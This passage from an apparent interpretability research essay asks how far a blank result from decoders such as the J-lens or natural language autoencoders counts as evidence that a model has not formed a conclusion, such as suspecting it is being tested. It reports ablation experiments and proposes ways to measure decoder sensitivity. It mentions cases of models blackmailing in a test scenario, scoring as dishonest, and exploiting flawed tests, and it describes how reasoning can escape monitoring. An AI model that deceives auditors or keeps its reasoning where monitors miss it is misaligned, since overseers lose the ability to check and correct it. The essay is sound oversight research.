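| Also seen in two-hop questions | Direct | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| | After remaining layers | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Seen only alone | Direct | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| | After remaining layers | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In phase 1, the lens could decode 92.1% of the bridges from the first kind of fact, although the model could answer almost no new two-hop questions. Copying the hidden state into a different question almost never made the model use the copied bridge. Ye and colleagues conclude that decodability doesn't explain when reasoning emerges. They also see no significant difference between the two kinds of fact in phase 2. That is fair for the copying method, but direct decoding with the lens gave 98.8% and 81.3%, so decodability follows reasoning somewhat more closely than they suggest.

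The lens can read the bridge early because the model processes the question from left to right. At the first relation, the model has no access to any relation that might follow. If the question ended there, the bridge would be the answer, so the model needs to have this one-hop answer ready anyway.

The table gives some reason to trust blanks. For every kind of bridge the model could reason with, the lens found at least 98.8% of the bridges. The same paper's evidence against trusting blanks comes from a side experiment in which training gave the model an incentive to keep its bridges decodable. They were decodable at first but soon stopped being so, apparently because a less readable format worked better for new questions.

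### Computations that bypass the J-space

A decoder can have a perfectly good word for a conclusion and still show nothing while the model uses it. Earlier, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right column without any numbers appearing in the J-lens. The J-lens paper repeats this on eleven passages and tests whether the count was hidden somewhere in the J-space. The researchers replaced every J-lens direction for a number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties, then gave the model three tasks:

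- **Continue the passage.** Numbers were almost completely absent from the lens, and the swap didn't move the line breaks.
- **State the line length.** Numbers appeared in the lens, and in one passage the swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".
- **Give the first letter of the line length.** Numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model only had to write a letter. The swap changed "F" to "S".

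In the first task, the blank result accurately reflects the J-space, but it is poor evidence of what information the model has, because the model tracks line length by some other means.

The lens can also show a word that doesn't affect the model's output. When Sonnet read passages in various languages, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often for every task, including continuing the text. But as in the earlier Spanish example, swapping the name changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in, and did not change the language in which it continued the text.

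### How much a blank should change an auditor's mind

Suppose an auditor gives a prior probability π to the model having formed some conclusion. The decoder detects the conclusion with probability s when it is there (the sensitivity) and reports it with probability f when it isn't (the false-alarm rate). After a blank, the probability that the conclusion is there anyway is

P(present | blank) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

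If the prior is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the probability that the model reached the conclusion even though nothing was decoded depends on the method's sensitivity. At 91% sensitivity, it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.855), or about 1%. At 16%, it is 0.084 / (0.084 + 0.855), or about 9%.

| Sensitivity | Probability after a blank | Probability after a detection |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1.0% | 67% |
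| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 16% | 8.9% | 26% |

The 91% is the share of two-hop questions for which Pepper and colleagues' decoder found the bridge. The 16% is the share of correct answers in the mathematics test for which NLA descriptions resembled a chain of reasoning. Neither is a proper estimate for an audit, because nobody measured the false-alarm rate of the two-hop search or knows how many of the mathematics answers involved a chain of reasoning at all. They serve here as a high and a low value.

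At the low value, a detection more than doubles the probability, while a blank result barely changes it. A weak decoder can therefore be worth running to find leads, even though a blank result from it is very little evidence.

Taking more readings from the same decoder is of limited help because the decoder tends to miss the same conclusions each time. If ten blank readings were independent, a decoder with a sensitivity of 16% would lower the probability from 10% to about 3%. But if a decoder can't express 30% of the conclusions an auditor cares about, never misses the others and never gives a false alarm, one blank reading lowers the probability from 10% to 0.03 / 0.93, or 3.2%, and a thousand more blank readings don't lower it further.

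### Why the two-hop figure doesn't carry over

Sensitivity depends on the conclusion as much as on the decoder, so the two-hop figure, one of the few that researchers have, shouldn't be assumed to hold for other kinds of conclusions. For example, the J-lens finds one-token concepts but misses many four-token ones in the same kind of question.

Two-hop questions also require the model to use the bridge, whereas a model can write code without putting "this is a test" into a reportable form. Like the word "adjective", an unprompted judgement could appear in the J-lens only when a question calls for it. A decoder's results on two-hop questions wouldn't show whether this happens.

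The 91% also covers only questions that Llama answered correctly, and the researchers knew which name to search for. If an auditor overlooks an unexpected judgement in the decoder's output, the result is the same as if the decoder had missed it.

An NLA's reconstruction score can't be used to determine whether its description left out a conclusion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the usual score of 0.6–0.8 compares vectors, not claims, so it doesn't mean that the descriptions contain 60–80% of the model's conclusions. The 20–40% that an NLA fails to reconstruct could, in principle, include the entire small J-space part, which carries most of what the model can report.

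A single NLA's sensitivity can also vary with the type of conclusion and the stage of training. Bazzani and Mossing found that every ability they tested improved early in training, but some later leveled off or declined while others kept improving. An auditor would need to measure sensitivity separately for each type of conclusion, using the version of the decoder in use for the audit.

### The best case for trusting a blank

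If a model can't reason about something without representing it where a decoder can read it, then decoding nothing is strong evidence that the model isn't reasoning about it. The best evidence that models have this limitation comes from removing J-space content. At each token, across a band of layers, the J-lens paper identified the ten most active J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 and set the hidden state's component along each to zero. It exempted directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect the model's reasoning more than its ability to say the answer.

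With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on grade-school math problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it doesn't have to hold a number internally once it has written it down.

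General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, since a badly damaged model shouldn't still do well on knowledge questions. A second experiment strengthens the case because it uses representations that the researchers found without the lens. They averaged hidden states over different prompts that imply the same bridge entity, then split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a part outside it. Across 90 two-hop questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match the new entity in 61% of cases. Swapping only the other part did so in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space content fixed. The part outside the J-space therefore seems to affect the answer mainly by changing what is inside it.

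Misleading an auditor in an unfamiliar situation would presumably take flexible reasoning, as answering a two-hop question does. If that reasoning also has to pass through the J-space, a careful search there that finds no sign of deceptive reasoning is evidence that there is none.

### Where that case runs out

The removal experiment shows that the J-space contains something the model needs, but not that a person would recognize it in the lens's readings. According to the paper's limitations section, the top words at some positions make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether these are noise or content they fail to understand. Some abstract concepts may be spread thinly over many words. The lens's developers also don't know whether its noisy readings in the first third of the network reflect the model or the lens.

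It is also hard to predict which tasks need the J-space, and the paper says it has no way to do so for an arbitrary computation. With the J-space removed, the model still did well on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but not on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering options. This is a serious problem for auditing because the model also still did well on classification, and deciding whether a prompt is a test looks a lot like classification.

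There is some evidence that this judgement passes through the J-space. In the blackmail scenario, removing the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" lowered the share of responses in which Sonnet said it was in a test from 71% to 3%, and raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda offers a more boring explanation, which is that the removal may mainly stop the model from writing those words, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect in the same direction.

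Practice could also take a behavior out of the J-space. The paper warns that, with enough reinforcement, a misaligned behavior might become automatic, the way keeping track of line length is. For example, a model that has learned over thousands of training tasks to exploit a certain kind of flawed test may no longer need the J-space to do it.

A search of the J-space can miss part of a tendency, even one that researchers instilled through the J-space. Researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, and it became more honest when nobody interrupted. They then removed the directions for a list of ethics-related words that had become more active. On a test about invented software bugs, training had lowered the dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, and the removal raised it back to 0.22. On a test with deceptive role-play instructions, training had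 lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, but the removal raised it only to 0.23. The improvement that remained on the second test came from words missing from the list or from changes that the lens doesn't capture.

The researchers say they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Nanda likewise thinks models don't always use this space and that the J-lens will miss some of what is in it.

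### Planting conclusions to measure sensitivity

To measure how often a decoder misses something, researchers need cases where they know it is present. The Taboo models provide such cases for single words. Karvonen and colleagues knew each model's secret word, so their oracle's 21% success rate is a sensitivity. That rate applies to secret words under that procedure, not to a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

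For a suspicion, the planted conclusions would have to be suspicions too, about as complex and unprompted as the one the auditor is looking for. A workable test might go like this:

1. Create situations that lead the model to a known judgement without asking for it, and matched situations that don't.
2. Confirm by other means, such as a change in behavior, that the model made the judgement.
3. Run the decoder on the same kinds of tokens and the same layers as in the real audit.
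4. Have someone who doesn't know the planted judgement read the output and report what they find.

The first set of situations gives the sensitivity and the matched set gives the false-alarm rate. If the decoder finds 30 planted judgements out of 30, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of such cases. With the prior and false-alarm rate used above, a blank would then leave a probability of about 1% that the model had made the judgement. A few dozen good test cases would be enough to make a blank quite informative for that one type of judgement.

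The hard part is making the cases realistic. Nanda suspects that training a model organism tends to make it think about its narrow training topic all the time. The reward-pleasing model fits this description, since "reward" and "bias" appeared even when it was multiplying two numbers. An aim that arose naturally may be much less conspicuous, so a sensitivity measured on a model organism could be far too high.

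Auditors could also test the decoder on judgements that the model eventually writes down, by running it on the text before the written statement and counting how often it finds the judgement early. These cases are easy to collect because nobody has to plant a judgement in the model. But a judgement that the model is willing to write is probably easier to decode than one it never writes, and some of these judgements may form only shortly before the model writes them. The test therefore wouldn't accurately measure the decoder's sensitivity. Still, if the decoder often found nothing right beside the statement, as in the blackmail transcripts, that would be a reason to doubt the decoder.

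### Combining decoders

A second decoder helps most if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two decoders each miss 40% of conclusions. The share missed by both is 16% if their misses are independent, and 40% if they miss the same conclusions.

In Denamganaï's test of whether a hint had caused a model's answer, a linear probe detected a signal that three text decoders (the NLA, the logit lens and an activation oracle) recovered little of. This shows that agreement among text decoders can be misleading. It doesn't prove that the model had drawn a conclusion about the hint's influence, because the probe may have detected a signal that merely accompanies that influence.

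A sensible combination would include a J-lens, a decoder for longer phrases, an NLA that reads several layers, and a probe for the specific judgement at issue. Researchers should run all four on the same planted cases and count how often all four miss the same case, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that the misses are independent, which nobody has shown.

### Training a model to be readable

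A more ambitious approach is to change the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes RECAP, which adds small linear predictors during training. Each predictor has to recover chosen content from a hidden state, and the model learns to make this possible while it learns to predict text:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × predictor loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts. The paper then tests the result with new probes that played no part in the training.

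In the synthetic setting, new probes could check only 37% of an NLA's claims about the chosen content without RECAP. With it, they could check all of them, with almost no loss in text prediction. In Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, probes were tested on whether they could tell if chosen words had occurred in the preceding text. RECAP raised their score from 0.77–0.80 to 0.95–1.00 for sets of 8 and 64 words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe's report that a word is absent is therefore much stronger evidence than it was without RECAP.

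The benefit covers only the content the developers choose. For other words, probes did no better than on the ordinary model. Readability also wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the predictors stay in place. A model can also store readable content without using it. Poor targets can fail without an obvious sign. With 512 rare words, for example, one predictor reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a new probe could read nothing. More generally, training a model against a decoder could make that decoder less reliable.

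Applying RECAP to an auditor's questions would be harder still. The predictors need correct labels, which are easy to get for a word in a text. The obvious label for "the model thinks this is a test" is whether the prompt is a test, which isn't the same as what the model believes. Training on that label could also teach the model to recognize tests better, which an auditor wants to avoid.
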